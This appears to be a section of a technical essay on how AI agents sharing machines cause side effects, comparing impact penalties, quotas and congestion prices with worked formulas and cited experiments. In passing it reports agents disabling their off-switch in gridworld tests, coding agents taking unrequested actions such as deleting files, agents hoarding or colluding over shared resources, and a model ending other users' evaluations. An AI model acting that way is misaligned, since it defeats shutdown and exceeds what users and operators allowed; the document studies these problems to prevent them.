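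This method needs a forecast because some actions cause damage only after a delay. For example, a vase placed on a moving belt is still intact one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both cases forward with the agent idle and compare the results. For a command that starts an endless loop, the forecast would have to extend to when the disk fills.

Doing nothing can also cause harm, so a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing can miss side effects. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill the coffee anyway, so a driving agent would incur no penalty for spilling it. A sandboxed agent with a port scan running in the background has a similar loophole. Doing nothing leaves the scan running, so the agent incurs no penalty at later steps for failing to stop it. The whole penalty has to fall on the command that started the scan.

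### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The designer also has to choose how to measure the deviation. Krakovna and colleagues first considered measuring how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But any irreversible change makes returning impossible and brings the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of its own reach:

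deviation = (1 ÷ |*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0), summed over every state *s*

Here |*S*| is the number of states, and *R*(*x*; *s*) is how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. In a deterministic environment, *R* is γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps on the shortest route and γ is a discount such as 0.99. If there is no route, *R* is zero. With γ = 1, the number of steps makes no difference and only irreversible losses count. If an action then makes one of ten reachable states unreachable, the deviation is 0.1, and if it makes five unreachable, it is 0.5.

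Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

*Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could collect on goal *i* if it took that action and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The training reward is

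task reward − λ × penalty ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)

Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 points if the agent does nothing. An action that changes these values to 7 and 8 has a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 5 ÷ (10 + 6), or about 0.21 points.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent facing shutdown can keep its abilities by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

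### Early experiments

These methods predate language-model agents, and the researchers tested them on simple learning programs in gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues trained each program for 10,000 runs and repeated the training 20 times. The table shows results for relative reachability with γ = 0.99, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the harmful one. In the box world, a program that takes the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck.

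| World | No penalty | Starting state as baseline | No action since the start | Only the latest action skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In the sushi and vase worlds, a penalty with the wrong baseline did far more harm than no penalty. The good results also depended partly on how the researchers chose β. For each penalty and world, they used the value that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. A developer facing an unforeseen side effect would have no such score for choosing β.

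Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small worlds and gave them 30 random auxiliary goals. None of the goals described the side effects being tested, but most of those side effects disappeared, and in some tests five random goals were enough. This is probably because wedging a crate into a corner or disabling a switch affects many goals at once. The table shows which agents avoided the harmful behaviour in each world.

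| Agent | Wedging a crate | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Undoing a rescue | Blocking a pallet meant for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, inaction since the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
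| Same, penalising only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction since the start | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The fully successful agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model still disabled the off-switch.

When the penalty's weight λ was above 1, the agents never went to the goal. Reaching it ended the run, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty then equaled the total it was divided by, so it came to λ after weighting, and an agent that earned 1 point for the goal was left with 1 − λ.

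Exact relative reachability is impractical outside such worlds because it compares every pair of states. A system described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility needs only one estimate for each auxiliary goal, so it was easier to scale.

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried the method in SafeLife, a larger grid game in which patterns of cells can grow and die on their own. According to Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, a single auxiliary goal, generated by a neural network, worked well at preventing side effects. *HarvestBench* (2026) explains that SafeLife checks whether an agent destroys structures in its path. The success therefore concerned damage to objects, and an agent may exhaust a shared resource without damaging anything.

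### Rewarding an agent for what others can do

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself could still achieve, whereas Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measure what others can achieve. In one of their examples, an agent keeps a tool from a shared shed for its whole shift, long after it has finished using it. The tool is undamaged and the agent can return it at any time, but other workers have to wait. A sandbox that holds memory or connections it no longer needs likewise keeps its neighbours from using them.

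When several agents act at once, the agent in training receives

α₁ × its own reward + Σ αᵢ × the expected reward of agent *i*

Each α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much that agent's reward counts. The agent in training may not know what the other agent is trying to do, so the expected reward is an average over guesses about the other agent's goal.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where two agents each had to make a box in a factory and had to share the only key. Each step carried a one-point penalty. The second agent followed fixed rules, and the table shows what the first agent learned to do with α₁ = 1.

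| Weight on the second agent's reward | What the first agent did | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Used the key first, then returned it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

A very small weight on the second agent's reward was enough to prevent almost all the harm. Returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 point and spared the second agent a loss of 90, so it was worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowered the first agent's reward by 8 points and spared the second agent a loss of 8, so the first agent waited only if it valued the other's reward more than its own.

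An agent that left with the key permanently blocked the other agent. The choice of who went first is closer to competition for a server, where both tenants finish but one has to wait.

Giving too much weight to others can also cause side effects. In a version of the experiment where the agents took turns, a high weight led the first agent to carry extra wood to the factory for the next one, although nobody had asked it to, and it lost 12 points by doing so. In another example, an agent that gave a high weight to one neighbour's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. A variant of the method avoids rewarding such favours by counting only outcomes that leave others worse off than they were at the start.

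The turn-taking version may also give an agent a reason never to finish, because it is penalized for harming others only when it stops. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step carries a penalty, future rewards count as much as immediate ones, and it is always possible to finish. Without a penalty for each step, a sandboxed agent might keep running and hold its resources indefinitely.

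The researchers leave two larger problems open: how to obtain realistic estimates of what others want, and how to find a general way to compare rewards that different agents measure on different scales. For example, one tenant might wait an extra second while another loses a day's computation.

### Applying the measures to a full connection table

Suppose an agent downloads a dataset through thousands of parallel connections instead of a few and finishes 60 seconds sooner. The connections fill the shared connection-tracking table for 120 seconds, and forty neighbours each wait that long to open a new connection. The table then empties and the neighbours continue, with nothing broken.

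Relative reachability with γ = 1 gives a penalty of zero, because every state that was reachable before is still reachable. With γ = 0.99 per second, delays count, but the penalty is still tiny. The agent could close its connections in about a second, so every state is at most one step further away, and *R* falls by no more than 0.01. This is true even if the agent actually keeps the connections open for two minutes, because the measure depends on what the agent could do next.

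The penalty is larger if the agent cannot clear the entries, for instance because they remain after its programs crash. A state that needs a new connection might then take 120 seconds longer to reach, which lowers *R* from nearly 1 to about 0.3. The formula averages this loss over all states, most of which may not need a connection.

A temporary shortage can also have permanent effects. If it causes a neighbour's job to miss its deadline and fail, the state in which the job finished on time can no longer be reached. Relative reachability could measure that loss, but only if its description of the world included the neighbours' jobs.

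An attainable utility penalty might apply when an agent fills the connection table, because holding every connection could make some of the agent's auxiliary goals easier to achieve and others harder. But the size of the penalty would depend on the change in the agent's own ability to achieve those goals, so it could be the same whether forty neighbours were waiting for a connection or none.

A measure based on others' rewards counts the delay directly. If a neighbour loses a point for each second of waiting, the neighbours together lose 40 × 120 = 4,800 points, while the agent gains 60. Any weight on their loss above 60 ÷ 4,800, or 0.0125, makes the slower download the better choice.

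The agent would still need to learn how its commands affect other tenants, which the sandbox hides from it. During training, a developer could run test programs alongside the agent, measure how long they wait, and use those delays as feedback instead of guesses. The agent would then have to be just as careful on machines where it gets no such feedback.

Harm that several agents cause together is harder to assign to any one of them, and such harm is the normal case for large batches of similar agents. Suppose ten agents each try to hold 30,000 established connections, and the table has room for 262,144. If any one of them did nothing, the other nine would still try to hold 270,000 and fill the table. A comparison with inaction could therefore give each agent almost no penalty, even though the ten together have blocked everyone else. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge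 of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing work had studied the side effects of a single agent, and listed settings with several agents as an open question.

### Testing language-model agents for side effects

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for side effects rather than trained them to avoid causing them. The tests usually check whether the agent did something its user had not authorised, rather than what impact it had.

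*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes, and a program checks the agent's changes against that list. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward an email, but two emails match the user's description, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, which an ordinary benchmark would have counted as full successes, the figure was 12.8%. The rate of unauthorised changes varied widely even between models that completed similar numbers of tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 made them in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, although both achieved the goal about 88% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. In a smaller test with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut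 unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the models' success rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

The scoring program ignores reads and failed actions, so an agent could repeatedly read a huge file or make thousands of failed requests without affecting its score.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests coding agents on harmless requests, such as tidying up a project, and records actions that go beyond the request. In one clean-up, three of four agents deleted an old settings file. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 500 scenarios and covers about 7,500 runs. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. This suggests the agent had been following the sentence rather than working out the limits from the task.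 A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), adapts its scenarios to each agent and covers 10,000 runs.

An agent may need to give something up to avoid harming its neighbours, and authorisation tests do not measure whether it will. *HarvestBench* measures this in a simulated setting where an agent can avoid killing animals only by using more fuel, and the task never mentions the animals. A similar test for shared machines could check whether an agent accepts a slower download to keep connections free for others.

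### Penalties for language-model agents

Developers can also penalise particular bad actions instead of measuring overall impact. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small language models with a reward for completing the task and a separate penalty each time a program detected an action that broke a rule.

One experiment used command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and penalised actions such as deleting whole directories and dropping databases. Violations fell from 3.71 per attempt to 0.66. The model took about three times as many productive actions as before, so it had not become passive. It solved only about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% without the penalty, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. Because both success rates were so low, the experiment cannot show how a penalty affects an agent that usually succeeds. On simpler simulated tasks, the models kept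 a high success rate and almost stopped breaking the rules.

Without a reward for success, the penalty caused success to fall to zero in every training run, because the safest policy was to do nothing. Li and Shi also found that a penalty should target a specific bad action. If it targets a lack of progress, the agent can again avoid it by doing nothing.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty for agents helping each other in ways that harmed an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of help that was harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%. The experiment used one model and 20 sequences of tasks.

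Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models without any further training. The agent proposes several actions and rates each one. Other models, called overseers, rate the same actions for problems such as harm or dishonesty. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

agent's rating − λ × Σ |overseer's rating of the action − its rating of a cautious baseline action|

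This replaces the *Q* values, which nobody can calculate for a language model's open-ended work, with ratings that are easy to obtain. It also replaces the fixed weight. After each action, the system updates the weight according to how much harm it observed:

new λ = λ + η × (harm observed − target rate)

With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, an action with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. The system therefore becomes more cautious after a harmful action and gradually less cautious after harmless ones. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches the target or falls below it, provided the baseline action is harmless and the overseers' ratings always distinguish other actions from it.

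They tested the method on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with human labels for unethical choices. The percentages below measure avoidable violations, meaning those beyond what the least harmful available option would cause.

| Setting | Violations | Average game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
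| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful option | 0% | 35.0 |

The system can use any numerical rating, so one overseer could estimate how many connections a command will open. But the update works only if harm is reported afterwards, so on a shared machine the platform would have to report when a command had slowed another workload. The guarantee also covers only the average, so the method is a poor safeguard against a rare command that brings down a whole server.

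### Counting the resources an agent uses

No penalty that researchers have tested on language-model agents seems to count the memory, processor time or connections an agent takes from other tenants. Some tests do measure resource use. In *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents get 300 jobs that each need several tools, and must decide when to start each tool. The researchers measured the resources each tool needs. A schedule fails if, at any moment, the tools running together need more than the machine has.

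In the benchmark, models that correctly worked out the order of the steps could still overload the machine by starting too many at once. Telling the models what each tool would need reduced the avoidable overloads, though the benefit varied by model. The benchmark covers only the combined load of an agent's own tools, so an agent could do well by using every gigabyte on the machine without exceeding the total, leaving nothing for a neighbour.

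Other experiments include several users but simulate the resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives four language-model agents a shared energy reserve that refills if they use it moderately. Each agent must keep its own electricity supply running, and nobody tells it to preserve the reserve. The paper calls the result "self-defeating over-appropriation" and suggests that the same problem could arise with computing capacity and services that limit requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of several agents that draw on the same credit for an outside service. It warns that agents that respect a shared resource can lose out to those that do not.

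A developer could combine these approaches by applying Li and Shi's kind of penalty to overloads. Software can check after each command whether the agent exceeded a set share of memory or connections, just as it checks for a deleted database. The penalty would have to start above a reasonable level of use, so that agents don't skip tests to save memory.

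## When do quotas work better than impact penalties?

Quotas work better when going slightly over capacity causes sudden failure, as it does with memory, or the operator cannot rely on the agent to cooperate. Penalties work better when harm grows gradually or the agent uses a resource that its operator does not control. The table compares quotas with a penalty on the agent's own resource use and a penalty on the harm it does to others.

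| | Quota | Penalty on own use | Penalty on harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | The capacity of each resource | The agent's use, and a fair charge for it | What each neighbour lost, and who caused it |
| An agent that does not cooperate | Stays within the limit | Ignores the penalty | Ignores the penalty |
| Harm that several agents cause together | Impossible if the limits add up to less than capacity | Less likely, because everyone uses less | Hard to divide between them |
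| Resources nobody counted | No protection | No protection | Some protection, if neighbours visibly slow down |
| Useful work lost | High, because capacity stands idle | High, because agents avoid harmless bursts | Low, if the measurements are accurate |

### One machine under each remedy

On the 64 GB machine with 40 sandboxes, twelve can burst to 4 GB at once, and a thirteenth forces the kernel to kill a process. An operator can rule this out with quotas while knowing little more than the machine's memory and the number of sandboxes. The kernel enforces the quotas on careless and hostile agents alike. But the operator has to run 16 sandboxes instead of 40, or cut each limit to 1.6 GB, in which case every command that needs more fails. When Li and colleagues reserved each sandbox's full allowance, the scientific computing tasks never used more than a fifth of the machine's memory.

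A penalty on the agent's own use might deduct 1 point per extra gigabyte, or 3.5 points for a burst. An agent that values a full test run at 3 points would then skip it. If the other 39 sandboxes were quiet, the burst would have harmed nobody, because the machine would have reached only 23.5 GB. If twelve others were already bursting, it would kill someone's process, but the penalty would still be 3.5 points, so no single rate suits both cases. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues more generally that an impact measure still needs some notion of which effects are good or bad.

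A penalty on harm to others would be zero in the first case and large in the second. However, the agent cannot tell the two cases apart, because its sandbox prevents it from seeing what its neighbours are running or how much a delay would harm them.

Agents may also overload a resource when they do know about the problem. In an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing capacity, and each requested between 2 and 8 units per round. If the requests came to more than 20, each agent received

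request × (20 ÷ total requests)²

Five requests of 4 units each would use the server fully. If one agent asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it receives 5.6 and they receive 2.8 each. The agent gains by asking for too much, even though the total the server delivers falls from 20 units to 16.7.

The agents saw a report on the overload after each round. Telling them to put the system ahead of their own results reduced the overload, but no wording of the instruction eliminated it. Some agents refused to cut their requests and left the others to do so. The instruction was given in a prompt, and a penalty during training might have changed the agents' behaviour more. The paper concludes that such systems may need hard constraints or stronger coordination.

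### Responsibility for the thirteenth burst

Suppose thirteen sandboxes burst at the same time and the kernel kills a process, a loss scored at 100 points. If any one of the thirteen had stayed idle, the machine would have needed 62 GB and nothing would have failed. A measure that compares each agent's action with inaction therefore gives each agent the full 100-point penalty, for a total of 1,300.

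If fourteen sandboxes burst, holding back any one of them would not stop the machine from running out of memory, so the same measure penalizes none of them. The fourteenth burst therefore reduces the total penalty from 1,300 points to zero. Judging each burst when it starts doesn't help much, because the whole penalty then falls on whichever sandbox started last, although it used no more memory than the others.

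Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a graded measure, the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made this participant's choice decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with an election. After a 6–5 vote, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. When *n* sandboxes burst at once on the 64 GB machine, each has a responsibility of 1 ÷ (*n* − 12).

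| Simultaneous bursts | Share of the harm charged to each by comparison with inaction | Responsibility of each | Sum of responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | All of it | 1 | 13 |
| 14 | None | 1/2 | 7 |
| 20 | None | 1/8 | 2.5 |
| 40 | None | 1/28 | 1.4 |

Each sandbox's responsibility falls gradually as more join in, but the figures add up to more than 1, so a developer cannot use them to divide the damage. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, would divide it by averaging each participant's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. Here, that gives each of the *n* sandboxes an equal share. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) report in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* that the Shapley value becomes impractical to compute for hundreds of agents that differ from one another.

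Whether an agent deserves a penalty also depends on what it could have known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility an agent should have expected, given its information. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

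An agent's degree of blame for starting a burst on the 64 GB machine depends on its neighbours. If the others each burst independently 5% of the time, this is about 2.5 in 10 million. If all 40 sandboxes are in their testing phase and burst 30% of the time, it is about 0.26. The same command is about a million times more blameworthy in the second case, and the agent cannot tell from inside its sandbox which case it is in.

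Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a central monitor to reduce harm from robots that do no damage alone but cause trouble together, for instance by carrying large shelves through one narrow corridor and blocking it for people. The monitor calculates a penalty for the group and divides it, giving more to the robots that could have reduced it most by acting differently. In a test with two real robots, this cut the rate of harmful encounters from 40% to 10%.

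Another penalty, adapted from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, adds other agents' rewards to an agent's own. With it, the rate was 47%, higher than with no penalty, because each robot bore only part of the penalty and took less care. The standard deviations were about five points, so this increase could be chance.

The monitor's formula works well for harm that grows with each extra robot, as in these experiments, but it would work badly for a memory shortage. With fourteen bursts, no single sandbox could have prevented the failure, so the formula would divide the blame equally among all forty sandboxes, including the 26 that were idle.

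### A price for congestion

A congestion price charges an agent for the extra delay or risk that its use causes others at that moment. On an empty machine the price is close to zero, so the agent is charged almost nothing for a harmless burst. The platform calculates the price from the load, so the agent doesn't need to observe its neighbours. The platform also charges for the risk in advance, so nobody has to divide the blame after a failure.

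Economists have long applied this idea to computers. MacKie-Mason and Varian's *Pricing Congestible Network Resources* (1994) describes the basic theory for servers, routers and websites. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) uses the idea to choose among language models. It adds the extra waiting each query causes across the whole system to that query's cost.

The price can be calculated exactly for the simple network link described earlier, where an average transfer takes *t* ÷ (1 − *u*) seconds. Here *t* is the time on an empty link and *u* is the share of capacity in use. One more transfer delays all the others by a total of

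*t* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)²

The table gives both figures for a 100 MB download over a 10 gigabit per second link.

| Utilisation | Time the download takes | Total delay it causes others |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 s | 0 s |
| 50% | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| 80% | 0.40 s | 1.6 s |
| 90% | 0.80 s | 7.2 s |
| 95% | 1.6 s | 30 s |

An agent that considers only its own waiting time underestimates the total delay it causes, and the error grows as the link fills. At 90% utilisation, other users lose nine times as much time as the agent spends waiting. A penalty for that lost time would make the agent take it into account.

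Some model providers already offer discounts for jobs that can wait and charge separate rates for reserved capacity, which *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) interprets as approximate congestion prices.

A price on resources works better when the agent can do the job with fewer of them. *PRICE* (2026) compared two systems that raised their prices as a small server filled up. The one that let users switch to a lighter version of a job accepted far more requests than the one that offered only a fixed size. The shape of the price curve made little difference. A coding agent could similarly use fewer resources by running its tests four at a time instead of sixteen.

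The agent also has to allocate its credits sensibly. *R^3-Bench* (2026) gave models six problems and one shared budget. When the budget was tight, models missed some problems that a better allocation would have solved, most often because they had used up the budget on other problems.

Agents that set the price through bids may also collude to keep it low. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested an auction in which each agent's share of a resource is proportional to its bid. If two equal agents both bid 0.5, each gets half the resource and a net gain of 0.50. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.90. Agents whose prompt explained this advantage learned to keep their bids low together. In larger groups, they did so only if they could see one another's individual bids, not just the total.

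Low bids leave the agents better off in this game, but on a shared machine the price would no longer reflect how scarce the resource was. An operator can avoid this problem by basing the price on measured load.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits

An operator rarely knows how much a gigabyte is worth to each agent, so either a penalty or a quota can be set at the wrong level. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which mistake does less harm when a regulator must choose between charging for an activity, such as pollution, and setting its amount directly.

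If the regulator knows everything, the choice doesn't matter, because for every limit there is a price that produces the same result. Under uncertainty they differ. A price fixes what one more unit costs but lets the amount vary, while a limit fixes the amount and lets the cost vary. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices is

Δ = σ² × (*B*″ + *C*″) ÷ (2 × *C*″²)

The formula concerns the supply of something useful, such as clean air. *B*″ is the rate at which the benefit of an extra unit changes as the supply grows, and it is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. *C*″ is the rate at which the cost of an extra unit rises, and it is positive. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about that cost. Prices are better when Δ is positive, meaning the cost of an extra unit rises faster than its benefit falls.

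The formula assumes that costs and benefits are approximately quadratic near the planned amount. It also assumes that the regulator is uncertain about the cost of an extra unit but not about how steeply that cost rises, and that this uncertainty is unrelated to any uncertainty about benefits. Finally, it assumes that producers know their own costs and maximise profit, and that the regulator cannot change its decision for some time. If the regulator could adjust continuously and producers responded at once, the comparison would no longer matter.

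Weitzman did not discuss computers, and this extension of the formula to a shared server is not a published result. The good being produced is free memory. Its benefit is the harm that neighbours avoid, and its cost is the work that agents give up by using less memory.

Suppose *C*″ is 2 and σ² is 16, which means the operator's estimate of a gigabyte's value to the agents is typically off by 4 points.

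| Situation | *B*″ | Δ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free memory, harm rises slowly | −0.5 | +3 | Price |
| Almost full, harm rises steeply | −10 | −16 | Limit |

If a gigabyte turns out to be worth 4 points more than the operator expected, agents facing a fixed penalty per gigabyte will use 2 GB more than planned. This does little harm on a machine with plenty of free memory and lets the agents finish valuable work, but on one that is almost full, the extra memory use does more damage than the work is worth.

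Running out of memory is an even more extreme case than the second row, because the harm jumps from almost nothing to a killed process. Weitzman wrote that when benefits have such a kink, the regulator "cannot afford being even slightly off the mark". Suppose a price leads each of the 40 sandboxes to burst for a quarter of the time, independently of the others. The machine can hold twelve bursts at once, and the average is ten, but thirteen or more sandboxes burst at once about 18% of the time. To bring that below 0.1%, the price would have to cut the average to about five. A rule that makes the thirteenth burst wait lets up to twelve sandboxes burst at once whenever they need to.

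Network delay rises gradually until the link is nearly full, which favours prices over quotas up to that point. *Airport congestion management under uncertainty* (Czerny, 2010) found a similar pattern in a model of airports. At a single airport, charging for congestion was better if the cost each flight imposed on others rose linearly, but a fixed number of slots could be better if that cost rose at an increasing rate.

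Weitzman also extended the formula to *n* producers whose costs have a correlation of ρ:

advantage of prices = ρ × Δ + (1 − ρ) × σ² × (*B*″ ÷ *n* + *C*″) ÷ (2 × *C*″²)

If the producers are independent, their unexpected needs partly cancel out and the total stays close to the plan. With 40 independent agents on the almost full machine, the formula gives +3.5, which favours prices. With perfect correlation it still gives −16, and limits are better once the correlation ρ exceeds about 0.18. A batch of copies working on similar tasks could easily be more correlated than that. Even for independent agents, the formula is too favourable to prices here, because a quadratic curve can't represent a sudden kill.

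Prices have one advantage over a limit on the total, because they help decide who gets the resource. In *Is the price system or rationing more effective ...?*, Weitzman concluded that prices do this better than rationing when needs differ widely and incomes are similar. Coding agents' memory needs vary from a few megabytes to several gigabytes, so prices should allocate memory well if the operator gives each agent about the same number of credits. If one project has far more credits than another, it could outbid a job that needs the memory more.

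### The best case for each remedy

Quotas work better than impact penalties mainly when operators don't control training. Most operators run models that another company trained, so they cannot change the objective or confirm what the model learned about shared resources. They can set a memory limit today, and it will still apply to next month's model. Quotas are also better when a single burst of resource use can end another agent's work, because a penalty typically lowers average harm without ruling out such bursts.

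The case for impact penalties is strongest when agents use services outside the operator's own machines. An operator can limit how many requests its sandboxes send to a public package registry, but it doesn't know how much load the registry can take or how many requests other companies' agents are sending. The registry can impose its own limits, though requests from thousands of sandboxes may reach it from a single address. An agent that has learned to reuse downloads and slow down when a service is overloaded would do so with any service it used. A developer could teach these habits by running a copy of the registry during training and penalising the agent when other clients of the copy have to wait.

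A penalty on measured delay could also cover resources that nobody thought to limit. Li and colleagues found no ready-made way to isolate memory bandwidth between sandboxes, and containers share hundreds of kernel records that have no quota. A test program run beside the agent during training slows down whether the cause is bandwidth, a kernel lock or something the developer doesn't know about.

Some side effects use almost no resources, as when the early version of Claude Mythos Preview ended other users' evaluations. Quotas and congestion prices cannot prevent such mistakes, but training that penalised disruption to other users might.

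### Combining limits, prices and training

A well-chosen combination of quota and penalty should do at least as well as either alone. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that a price with a floor and a ceiling on the quantity includes a pure price and a pure limit as special cases, and credits the idea to Roberts and Spence (1976).

On the 64 GB machine, a combination might work as follows, with each sandbox keeping its own 4 GB ceiling.

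| Bursts under way | Memory in use | Rule for the next burst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 20 to 37.5 GB | Starts free of charge |
| 6 to 9 | 41 to 51.5 GB | Starts if the agent pays a price that rises with the load |
| 10 | 55 GB | Waits until another burst ends |

This leaves 9 GB, or 14% of the machine, for the kernel and for commands that grow unexpectedly, which is enough for two such bursts. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests a similar reserve of 10% to 15% when several agents share a budget.

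The penalty for starting a burst could equal the added risk of a kill multiplied by the work a kill would destroy. If a kill destroys 30 minutes of work and the seventh burst raises the chance of a kill by 0.1 percentage points, the penalty is 1.8 seconds of work. If the tenth burst raises the chance by 5 percentage points, the penalty is 90 seconds. An agent that would lose one minute by waiting should therefore start the seventh burst but wait before starting the tenth.

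The estimates behind these rules will sometimes be wrong, so the platform also needs a way to undo mistakes. In Li and colleagues' system, if processor use or memory traffic stays above 85% of capacity for three seconds, the platform stops the commands that most exceed their reservations, restores their sandboxes from a saved copy, and reruns the commands later. This happened to at most 0.44% of commands and added less than 2% to processor use. A three-second delay is too long for the shortest memory bursts, so the ceilings and the reserve still have to contain those.

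Over longer periods, prices can determine quotas. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes regular auctions, such as weekly ones, in which teams buy computing quotas. Bidding starts higher for clusters that are already busy, and ordinary scheduling software then enforces the purchased quotas as hard limits.

Training could add habits that neither limits nor penalties on resource use produce on their own, such as ending background processes and closing connections after a task. This takes the agent very little effort and frees resources that others may need, so even a small penalty during training for failing to clean up should be enough to teach the habit.

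Training agents to check the load before a heavy command is less straightforward, because copies of one model may all react in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 16 agents chose between a server that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. In one test, agents running GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all twelve groups, all 16 agents first chose the larger server. The ten whose jobs were not processed then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting after that all moved back. The jobs finished sooner when the agents could not see the request counts.

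Forty copies of an agent that see the same low price could likewise start forty test suites at once. In a related experiment, Ezaki and colleagues found a simple partial remedy, which was to give each agent a different number without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this spread the requests across the servers, and more jobs finished. A platform could get a similar effect by adding a random delay before each command.

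More sophisticated agents do not necessarily avoid this problem. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied groups of seven agents that ran very small language models and competed for one resource. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of them at a time, diverse agents that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that requested it at random. The random agents had an advantage, since Johnson set their request rate to match the capacity. The 64 GB machine can hold bursts from twelve of its 40 sandboxes at once, or 30%, which is well within the range where random requests did best.

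Outside services don't publish a congestion price, so an agent has to judge their load from slow replies and refused requests. A developer could train the agent to respond to these signs by waiting a random time and then asking for less. The operator could still cap the agent's total requests in case the training fails.
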